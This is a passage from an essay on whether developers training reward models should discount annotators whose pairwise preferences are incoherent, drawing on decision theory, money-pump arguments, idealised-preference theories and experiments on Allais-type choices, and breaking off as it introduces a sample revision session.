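| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
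| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The sensible buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A, and the three preferences form a cycle. Suppose that with unlimited time the buyer would rank the cars A, B, C. The sensible rule then gets two of the three comparisons right, and the simple rule gets none. A transitivity test would give the simple rule a perfect score and the sensible rule the lowest possible score.

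An annotator follows the same kind of rule if they choose the more accurate response unless the difference is slight, in which case they choose the clearer one. Thorstad also argues that people do better when they have several methods to choose from, but that using several creates more opportunities for inconsistency. An annotator who judges code by running it and poems by how they sound will probably be more accurate than one who judges both by how tidy they look.

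The buyer could instead score each car on price and safety together and choose the highest total. That method would be transitive and might do better than either shortcut. The example therefore shows only that the better of two shortcuts may be the less coherent one, not that accuracy requires incoherence. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens among annotators. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad draws the more modest conclusion that people have to balance coherence against accuracy, and that incoherent answers alone do not prove that someone is irrational.

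### From probabilities to preferences

Most of this evidence concerns probabilities, where coherence has a mathematical advantage that it lacks for preferences. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. The squared errors total $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$ whether or not it rains. A coherent forecast of 50% and 50% would total 0.50 in both cases, so it is more accurate whatever the weather. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, given suitable measures of both.

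Making a circle of preferences coherent does not guarantee greater accuracy. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become transitive by reversing any one of the three choices, so coherence alone is no basis for choosing which to reverse. If the correct order is A, B, C, the annotator has two of the three comparisons right. Reversing the third choice makes all three right, but reversing either of the others leaves only one right. Choosing which to reverse at random would therefore lower their expected accuracy from 67% to 56%.

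There is also little direct evidence on whether transitive choices are more accurate. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers still need to examine this, both in theory and by experiment. Until they do, how well the results on probabilities apply to choices depends on what the developer wants the annotators' judgements to match.

These findings carry over best to questions with a correct answer, such as which of two programs runs or which of two statements about a medicine is true. Annotators who know the answer will give it every time, so consistency is some evidence of knowledge, as it was for the students who knew about Armstrong. The main danger is a misconception that annotators share, which a modest set of pairs with known answers would reveal.

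If the developer wants to learn what each annotator personally prefers, the stable view is correct by definition, so $m=1$ and repeat agreement measures accuracy. But the voting weights no longer make sense, because they assume that everyone is trying to report the same answer. If a steady annotator likes formal letters and an erratic one likes friendly letters, both can be right about themselves. Giving the erratic one less weight makes the reward model favour formal letters without correcting the erratic annotator's errors. The developer could instead ask the erratic annotator more often, so that the noise partly cancels, as it did for Clara.

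For the two goldfish poems, there may be no correct answer beyond what people like. If so, $m$ and accuracy are both undefined, and a developer who still wants to favour the steadier reader needs a reason other than accuracy.

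## Whether rational preferences must be coherent

One possible reason to weight annotators' feedback by its coherence is that incoherent preferences are irrational in themselves. The best-known argument for this is that people who act on such preferences can end up paying money and gaining nothing. If the argument works, an annotator's circular choices between poems are irrational even when nobody can say which poem is best.

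### The utility axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Lambert cites as the justification for a single score, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list the theorem's four axioms, which in plain words are:

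- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: preferences vary smoothly with probabilities. If a good response is better than a dull one and a dull one is better than a harmful one, then a gamble between good and harmful beats the dull response when the odds are good enough and loses to it when they are bad enough.
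- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two lotteries does not change which one the person prefers.

People can break the last axiom without noticing. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), someone prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options.

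Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery X. This result is about representation. It does not follow that anyone ought to have preferences of this kind, and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not claim so in any of the three editions of their book. That conclusion requires a separate argument that each axiom is a demand of reason.

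Annotators choose between finished responses, so only completeness and transitivity apply directly to their choices. For a finite set of responses, these two axioms guarantee that the responses can be scored in order of preference. Developers later treat the scores as utilities of lotteries when they train a language model to raise its average score over randomly sampled responses. But they have usually not asked annotators whether a model that alternates between superb and poor responses is better than one that is always decent.

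The axioms apply only to preferences held at the same time. An annotator who prefers the shorter response in March and the longer one in April has changed their mind, which violates none of the four axioms. Repeat agreement, or how often an annotator makes the same choice again, therefore does not test the axioms.

### The money pump

Gustafsson begins with a job candidate who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean knows these preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract.

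| Candidate gives up | Candidate gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Full professorship, $5,000 | Assistant professorship, $6,000 | $20 |
| Assistant professorship, $6,000 | Associate professorship, $5,500 | $40 |
| Associate professorship, $5,500 | Full professorship, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate has paid $60 for the contract they started with, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

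A candidate who knows what offers are coming can avoid the trap. They can see that if they accept the second trade, they will also accept the third and end up with the full professorship and $60 less. They would rather keep the assistant professorship, so they stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for a job they prefer to the original.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a sequence that works even on people who plan ahead. Adapted to this example, the candidate holds the full professorship and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the candidate accepts one:

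1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

The candidate would accept the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the assistant professorship, and since they prefer the associate professorship, they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then lead to the associate professorship. If they still prefer the full professorship to the associate one after paying $20, they will accept the first offer and pay for something they already had.

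The candidate could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a person but argues that rationality does not require this kind of resolve. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational. By the third offer the candidate prefers the assistant professorship, as they knew they would when they made the plan, so he sees no reason for them to stick to it. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, by which only the options still ahead should affect a choice. This is probably the most questionable step in the argument, because someone who keeps to a plan to avoid being exploited does not seem obviously irrational.

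Most people will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, so it is enough that exploitation is possible. He also says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

That protects the money-pump argument from contrary evidence but makes it less useful to a developer. An annotator normally earns the same fee whichever response they pick, and has nothing to trade. A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle, however incoherent its annotators were, so a developer does not need coherence weights to protect the annotator or the model from a money pump.

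### Evidence of real costs

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. Of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and intransitivity, none demonstrated that a real person had been continually exploited.

They also searched for studies of preference reversals, in which people's choices conflict with their valuations. For example, someone chooses lottery ticket A over ticket B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. An annotator who chooses one response but gives the other a higher rating shows the same pattern.

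Arkes and colleagues' search found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether preference reversals cost people money. In those experiments, participants soon learned to avoid reversals or at least reduce their losses. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another, reversals in a group with no limit on trades fell from 55 to one after three transactions. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of costly incoherence. They received ten suggestions and thought only one, a study of hypothetical bets, deserved further scrutiny.

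Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence may be harmful despite the lack of evidence, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. The four experiments also suggest that people become coherent when they can see that incoherence hurts them. Annotators rarely get that kind of feedback, so there is less reason to expect their preference reversals to disappear.

This evidence does not contradict Gustafsson, who makes no claim about how much incoherent preferences are likely to harm the people who have them. It undermines the idea that such people generally manage their affairs badly, which a developer might take as a reason to trust their judgement less. However, the developer needs to know whether their feedback makes the reward model worse, and none of these studies measured that.

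Arkes and colleagues also argue that full coherence is out of reach. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have to check 4,498,500 pairs for consistency. (At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the six years the paper gives.) Gustafsson has a good reply for preferences. A person needs only a method for making comparisons, just as a calculator can add without storing the answer to every sum. An annotator who scored each response by a fixed rule would have transitive preferences without checking them for consistency.

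### Consistency and the chooser's aims

The economist Amartya Sen argued that there is "no way of determining whether a choice function is consistent or not" without considering something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or norms. In his example, which Arkes and colleagues retell, a fruit basket reaches a polite dinner guest with one apple left, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Removing one apple therefore changes his choice between the other apple and nothing. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, that the best option in a set must still be the best when some of the others are removed. But the guest is following a sensible rule, which is not to take the last apple.

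Suppose an annotator compares a blunt and a gentle explanation of why a command deleted a user's files. She prefers the blunt one when the user is an engineer trying to restore a hospital's records, and the gentle one when the user is a student who has lost a term's work. Her choices are consistent if she wants each user to get the help they need, but inconsistent if she was instructed to reward the most direct answer regardless of who asks. A researcher who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she is consistent.

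The other responses on the screen can also give an annotator a good reason to change her ranking. She might prefer a reassuring reply about a headache to one that recommends seeing a doctor today, then rank the doctor recommendation first after a third reply mentions that the user's medication can cause bleeding. This breaks the same rule that the dinner guest broke, but she changed her ranking only because the third reply taught her something.

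The philosopher John Broome showed that describing the options more finely can make an apparent cycle disappear. In his example, which Gustafsson also discusses, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Staying at home out of boredom with sightseeing is arguably a different option from staying at home out of fear, and if the two are counted separately, there are four options and no cycle.

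Under the same treatment, a blunt answer to the engineer and a blunt answer to the student are separate options for the annotator. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this, since each score depends on the prompt as well as the response. The annotator's choices can still falsely appear contradictory if the developer keeps only the user's last message and discards the earlier conversation that explained who the user was. This is worth checking before blaming the annotator.

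However, this method can excuse any apparent inconsistency. If someone described "the blunt answer on the left" and "the blunt answer on the right" as different options, no annotator would fail a swapping test. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. This rule excludes differences in screen position but probably allows differences in the student's distress. Somebody still has to decide which differences a reasonable person may care about, so even a test of consistency alone depends on a judgement about values.

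### Incomparable responses

Completeness rules out finding two options too different to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither country without considering them equally good.

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used what is now called the small-improvement argument to show that this is different from indifference. Suppose a user whose mother has died asks what to do next. Response A explains the paperwork, response B is mostly consoling, and an annotator has no preference between them. Now someone adds a useful phone number to A, which makes it slightly better. If A and B had been exactly equal, the improved A would have to beat B. But the annotator may still have no preference between the improved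 A and B, so A and B were not equal in the first place. (Chang's own view is that such options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal.)

One objection is that the annotator does have a preference but cannot tell what it is. That may sometimes be true, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences really were incomplete.

Most annotation software requires a choice. If the annotator picks at random whenever B is involved, but picks the improved A over the original 95% of the time, her choices look like this:

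| Comparison | Her choices | What the best-fitting scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Improved A against A | 95% to 5% | 79% to 21% |
| Improved A against B | 50% to 50% | 66% to 34% |
| B against A | 50% to 50% | 66% to 34% |

The annotator's choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as those of someone who tosses a coin for all three comparisons. Yet she has made almost no errors, since her only preference is for the phone number. The reward model's scores understate that preference and imply two others that she doesn't have, because no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

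A developer could use this pattern to tell her apart from a careless annotator, who would also miss the phone number. The developer would add a slightly improved copy of one response to some of the repeated pairs. The test would not prove that A and B are incomparable, because two nearly identical responses may be easier to compare. But it would show that she is paying attention, which is probably what the developer most needs to know.

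### Cycles from several criteria

An annotator can also produce a cycle by applying a reasonable rule to several criteria. Suppose three responses rank as follows.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An annotator who prefers whichever response is better on most criteria can have cyclic preferences, even if her ranking on each criterion is transitive. If A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and warmth, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

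In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May produced this pattern in an experiment. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with rankings arranged as in the table. Seventeen students (27%) made circular choices, all in the direction that counting criteria predicts. If they had been guessing, the chance of all 17 going the same way would have been about 1 in 65,000. A developer who looked only at the rate of circular choices might miss this and conclude that the students were guessing, because one would expect a rate of 25% from coin tosses.

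Amos Tversky, a psychologist, found another source of cycles in 1969. He used five gambles, which ranged in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a circle. The chances looked much the same in neighbouring gambles, so participants tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the two ends of the range, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the better chance. Tversky had picked these eight participants out of 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they would behave this way, so his experiment shows that people can be systematically intransitive, but not how common this is.

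Thorstad's car buyer, who disregards small differences in price, goes round in a circle for the same reason.

Arkes and colleagues argue that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible. That seems too strong for cases like the one in the table, because the annotator, like the car buyer, could add up points for each criterion. But she would need to know how much accuracy a given amount of warmth is worth, and she may have no view about that. (Adding up the ranks in the table gives every response a total of six, so even this method would not settle the matter.)

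If a developer gives an annotator's feedback less weight because her preferences form a cycle, the reward model learns less from three sound rankings. Asking her to judge accuracy, brevity and warmth separately would preserve those rankings. The developer would then have to decide how to combine the criteria, which is arguably the developer's job anyway.

### Reasons to be coherent

Niko Kolodny, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose an annotator believes that A is more accurate than B, B more accurate than C, and C more accurate than A. At least one of these beliefs must be false. If she checks the facts and corrects whatever is false, she removes the incoherence without needing a separate rule against it. If she cares only about coherence, she might reverse a true belief instead. On this view, incoherence is at most a sign that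 she has not responded properly to her reasons, and a developer should care about those reasons directly.

Alex Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that structural rationality, which is having coherent attitudes, is a separate demand from substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. Someone with misleading evidence may have good grounds for each of several attitudes that clash, and Worsnip holds that something is still wrong with the combination. He also thinks that part of what makes attitudes incoherent is that people tend to revise them when they see them clearly side by side.

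A developer could test whether the annotator's three choices conflicted by showing them to her together. If she wants to change one, they probably did, but if she explains that the first concerned an engineer and the last a student, they probably did not.

Even if Worsnip is right that rationality requires coherence, the developer can't infer from this which judgement to discount. Neta agrees that rationality requires coherence, but *Coherence* describes it as a "wide-scope" constraint, meaning that it rules out a combination of attitudes without ruling out any particular one. For example, it is irrational to believe both that a program runs and that it does not, but we can't infer from this whether the program runs.

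Neta also counts some changes of mind as incoherent, though these changes don't violate the utility axioms. In one of his examples, a man called Vanya prefers chocolate until he orders it, then prefers vanilla until he orders that, and so can never be satisfied. An annotator who reversed every choice as soon as she made it would be in a similar position, but not one who changed her mind once after reading more about the subject.

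### The case against expected utility as a norm

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that maximising expected utility is not the right standard for people or for AI systems. Much of their case concerns completeness. Gustafsson's argument for that axiom starts with someone who has no preference between A and B. They swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Each swap seems acceptable, but they end up with something worse than they started with. Gustafsson accepts that a cautious person would refuse the first swap, and he adds further offers that would lead even a cautious person to pay up front.

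Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with Elliott Thornley's rule against accepting anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Sami Petersen later proved that a rule of this kind protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Following the rule means remembering options that are no longer available, which violates Gustafsson's separability principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the principle, and it is hard to see why people should have to disregard the options they gave up when remembering them can prevent exploitation.

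Their other objections do not depend on money pumps. For many utility functions, no efficient method can find the choices that maximise them, so a person or machine with limited time may do better with an approximation. The standard also excludes very little, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. Finally, the standard takes preferences as given, so people can use it to work out how to pursue what they want, but not to judge whether they have good reasons for wanting it.

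The last objection matters most for annotators. Someone who consistently prefers insulting responses satisfies all four axioms and would get full weight under a coherence score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on, such as the standards for a good general-purpose assistant. An annotator's judgements would then count to the extent that they applied those standards well.

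Their argument gives less support to an annotator with a genuine cycle. They report that many decision theorists would drop completeness but still require that a person's preferences could be extended into a complete and coherent set. Someone who has no preference between A and B meets this condition, but someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not, because adding more preferences would not remove the cycle.

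### Finding the judgement at fault

When a correct ranking exists, a cycle proves that at least one judgement is wrong, but the number of cycles does not reliably indicate the number of errors. Suppose an annotator compares nine responses in all 36 pairs and makes one mistake. If she reverses the best and worst responses, each of the seven in between forms a three-way cycle with those two, and her coefficient of consistency falls to 0.77. If she instead reverses the best and second best, there are no cycles and her coefficient stays at 1, as it would if she got all 36 comparisons backwards.

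A developer who uses the coefficient as a weight would therefore give the annotator with one serious slip less influence than the one who is always wrong. The weight would also apply to her 35 correct judgements.

The circles themselves are more useful than the total. All seven include her choice between the responses she usually ranks first and last, and reversing that choice would remove them all. It therefore looks like a mistake, but it may be her only correct judgement about the last-ranked response. Suppose that response is really the best, but its formatting is so poor that she rejected it in seven of its eight comparisons. Reversing the odd choice would make her preferences coherent but remove the one time she looked past the formatting. The developer could instead fix the formatting, show her the pair again, and ask which response she prefers and why.

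## Informed and idealised preferences as a standard for annotators

An old idea in moral philosophy is that what should count is what people would prefer under better conditions, even if they say something else now. Philosophers call these preferences informed or idealised. Fixing the formatting and asking again applies this idea on a small scale. Most versions of the idea support correcting an annotator's judgement but give no reason to weight the annotator's feedback less.

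### Preferences with the mistakes removed

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their choices, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Ben, for example, always picks the more confident of two answers about medicines. If he wants correct answers and mistakes confidence for correctness, then in 80 of his 100 pairs his manifest preference is for the wrong answer and his true preference is for the right one.

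Harsanyi took it for granted that rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so true preferences are coherent by assumption. But he also gave everyone's preferences equal weight in working out what is best for society. An incoherent answer is therefore a reason to look for the person's true preference, and the person still counts as much as anyone else. (He did exclude antisocial preferences such as malice and envy, however coherent they were.)

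Coherence matters less in Richard Brandt's 1979 account. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood might not survive. Two conflicting desires might both survive, so passing the test does not make a person coherent. Brandt also insisted that any change in desire come from the facts alone, not from rewards, punishments, value-laden language or the prestige of whoever presents them.

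Peter Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear liquids would help. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which can differ from what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. This difference matters for annotators who judge on behalf of other people. A pharmacologist might prefer to read a dense technical reply herself but want a frightened patient to get a plain one. Coherence enters Railton's account only because the informed Lonnie reasons without mistakes. Railton uses it to correct what Lonnie wants, not to penalise him for having wanted the wrong thing.

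### Competent judges and considered judgements

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) came closer to selecting people. He hoped to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest by working backwards from good judgements. He selected the judges first and then their judgements.

Rawls's competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for their own biases, and can imagine what is at stake for each side. Rawls does not include consistency among these traits. He also refused to define competence by what a judge says in particular cases, because he planned to support principles by showing that competent judges apply them, and the argument would be circular if he had chosen the judges for applying them. A coherence score avoids this circularity, since it favours no particular verdict. But Rawls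 wanted traits that are necessary for coming to know something, and Thorstad's example of the car buyer suggests that coherence may not be one.

Stability comes in when Rawls selects judgements. A "considered judgement" has to meet seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one.
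- The judge has looked carefully at the facts and heard all sides.
- The judge feels certain.
- The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.
- The judge did not reach it by deliberately applying an ethical principle.

Rawls discards all of the competent judges' judgements on a type of case if their decisions change from one day to the next, or if they split evenly between yes, no and don't know. His stability condition therefore requires judges to agree with themselves over time and with each other. It excludes even the judgements of someone who never wavered on that type of case, and someone who did waver still counts in full on other types. The nearest equivalent for annotators is the item reliability score that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, which lowers the weight of a comparison without changing the annotator's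 weight.

Rawls could drop unstable cases because he was looking for general principles, which he could then apply to hard cases. A developer who dropped unstable cases would have the same problem as one who trains only on clear pairs.

Rawls's last condition would also exclude some of the most consistent annotators. Someone who follows a written rule, such as "prefer the shorter reply unless it omits a safety warning", will score well on coherence, but her answers are evidence about the rule rather than her own view. Such answers are what a developer wants if annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgement to new cases, but they are no use for learning what people value.

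Once he has the considered judgements, Rawls looks for principles from which any competent person could reproduce them case by case. A reward model similarly uses scores to reproduce judgements, but Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply, so that anyone could check a surprising verdict against them.

### Extrapolated wishes

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended idealisation to the whole of humanity with "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converged. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so box B is what he really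 wants.

"Coherent" here refers mainly to agreement between different people's idealised wishes. Yudkowsky called contradictions within one person "muddle", and used "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what the person would want. Someone who is muddled about a question adds little to the agreement on that question but loses no influence on other questions. Yudkowsky also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. An annotator with a clear but unusual wish could therefore still count as an objector, whereas a method like RGPO would treat her as unreliable. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so the proposal doesn't give a developer any weights to use.

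Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, starts with a person's actual preferences, which are partial and often conflict. He would combine them into one set, guided by the person's own views about how to combine them. Consistency would override other preferences only as far as the person values it.

The annotator who rewarded frank criticism of a student's essay also rewarded flattery of a weak business plan. If someone points this out and she says she wants one standard of candour for everybody, at least one of her judgements should change. If she says a uniform standard matters less to her than getting each case right, both should stand. Armstrong notes that people who can't find the flaw in an argument don't always change their views, and he thinks we wouldn't want them to, especially if they are not very good at arguing.

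Armstrong would briefly explain the contradiction to the person and ask for a verdict. Because the verdict may depend on how the question is put, he would look at the range of answers the person gives when the evidence is reordered or they have more time to think. If the answers nearly always fall on one side, that side is a strong candidate for the person's real view. If small changes shift the answers, the preference is weak. He expects people like himself to converge on whether the expected number of lives saved should dominate medical decisions, and to diverge on population ethics. This is a kind of coherence test, but it measures how firmly someone holds a single verdict, and any weight would apply to that verdict.

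### When idealisation changes the person

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that a fully informed version of a person could speak for that person. Sobel pointed out that some experiences exclude others. For example, nobody can know first-hand what it is like to live in a closed religious community, unaware of any alternative, while also knowing the alternatives. Rosati argued that taking in all that information could change someone's personality so much that the resulting preferences would in effect be another person's, and it is not clear why the original person should defer to them.

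This can happen to annotators on a small scale. A beginner in statistics prefers a reply that explains averages with slices of pizza, but after a degree in the subject she prefers the formula. She is better informed and probably a worse guide to what beginners find helpful. Railton's question, what she would want her earlier self to read, helps only if she remembers what used to confuse her. It is safer to give annotators small, relevant facts, for instance that one reply gets a dose wrong. Such a fact can correct a judgement without turning the annotator into a different kind of reader.

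### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal coherent preferences. A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory and reasoning, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first, and he might not be able to work out which of the two desires is the real one. The order of two responses could sway an annotator in the same way, even one who reads both carefully.

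An annotator's choices alone cannot show which ones are errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits very different combinations of preferences and errors, even if one favours simpler explanations. Someone who always picks A may prefer A, or may prefer B and systematically act against that preference. A developer who wants to remove an annotator's errors therefore needs information beyond the choices, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the annotator.

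A famous case shows how hard the answer can be to interpret. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was developing his own axioms of rational choice. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He later laid the gambles out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
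| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes. His "sure-thing principle", a close relative of the independence axiom, requires him to ignore those tickets. The two choices are then identical, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

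Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, found no error of the usual kind in Savage's original choices. He had known every prize and probability when he first chose, and he had not lost his self-control. The conflict came from describing the same gambles in two ways, and he settled it in favour of the ticket description because he approved of that description. Another person could follow every step, notice the same conflict and give up the other preference instead.

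Dietrich and colleagues consider whether a structured interview could take other people through Savage's reasoning. One advantage is that it would judge errors by each person's own standards. But it would produce coherent preferences only if the person approved of some way of describing the options that led to such preferences, and nothing guarantees that.

This objection is stronger against economists who claim to uncover an existing preference than against a developer who asks an annotator to reconsider. The developer can accept a judgement that the annotator reaches now, knowing the relevant facts, and is willing to stand by.

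### Whether people want to be coherent

Savage wanted his preferences to be coherent, but he had a theory to defend. Mongin (2019) describes several early experiments on whether other people also want coherent preferences. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people Allais-type choices and showed them arguments for and against the axiom. He then interviewed them about their reasons, and their answers shifted towards the axiom. But they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as attempts to persuade them.

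In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose again instead of interviewing them. Their 29 participants made Allais's two choices and then read an argument against the pattern they had shown. Those who had broken Savage's principle read a defence of it by a fictional "Dr S", and the others read a reply by "Dr A". At first, 59% chose as Allais expected. According to Dietrich and colleagues, most people in both groups kept their original choices. Mongin reports that 17 of the 29, again 59%, chose as Allais expected in the final round.

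Slovic and Tversky also tried the reverse order with new participants, who rated the arguments first and then chose. This time the ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, while the choices clearly followed Savage's principle. They could not reconcile the results and drew no overall conclusion.

The original sample was tiny and the money was imaginary. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after reading an argument, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched after reading the case for it, and 31 of the 87 who had followed it switched to Allais's pattern after reading the case for that. Many people could evidently see the point of whichever argument they had just read.

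Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a design that did not require the experimenter to argue for either side. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at general rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could let each rule choose for them or keep the choice for themselves, and real money depended on these decisions. For example, if someone who had adopted transitivity chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them.

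Each of the six standard rules had a deliberately silly opposite, such as giving people C over A if they preferred A to B and B to C. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each standard rule and 11% adopted each opposite, so they were not simply agreeing with every rule they saw.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, selected because people often break the rules in such choices. Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. An annotator's contradictions are therefore poor evidence that she doesn't care about being consistent.

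Finally, participants saw each conflict between their rules and their choices on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
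| Take the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the silly opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed both.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves regard as mistakes. For annotators, the separate rows are more useful than that total. Repetition and transitivity, the two rules that apply to comparisons between responses, were among the rules people were keenest to restore. Independence, the rule closest to the one Slovic and Tversky tested, got much less support. The two experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because in both, most people who had broken that kind of rule did not change their choices to fit it.

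Lotteries are simpler than chatbot responses, and people may have fewer good reasons to reverse a choice between them, so we can't assume that annotators would revise four-fifths of their reversals. But the results suggest that many people want to know when they have contradicted themselves, and giving their feedback less weight gives them no chance to resolve the contradiction.

### A revision session, step by step

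A developer can show annotators where their own judgements conflict, let them revise or stand by their answers, and train the reward model on the resulting answers. Suppose Hana has compared 200 pairs of replies to people asking for advice. She judged 20 of the pairs twice and changed her choice on three. In one of these, a user asks whether to tell their employer about an illness. Reply A lists the user's legal rights, and reply B asks what they are worried about. Hana chose A on 3 March and B on 17 March. A session could go as follows.

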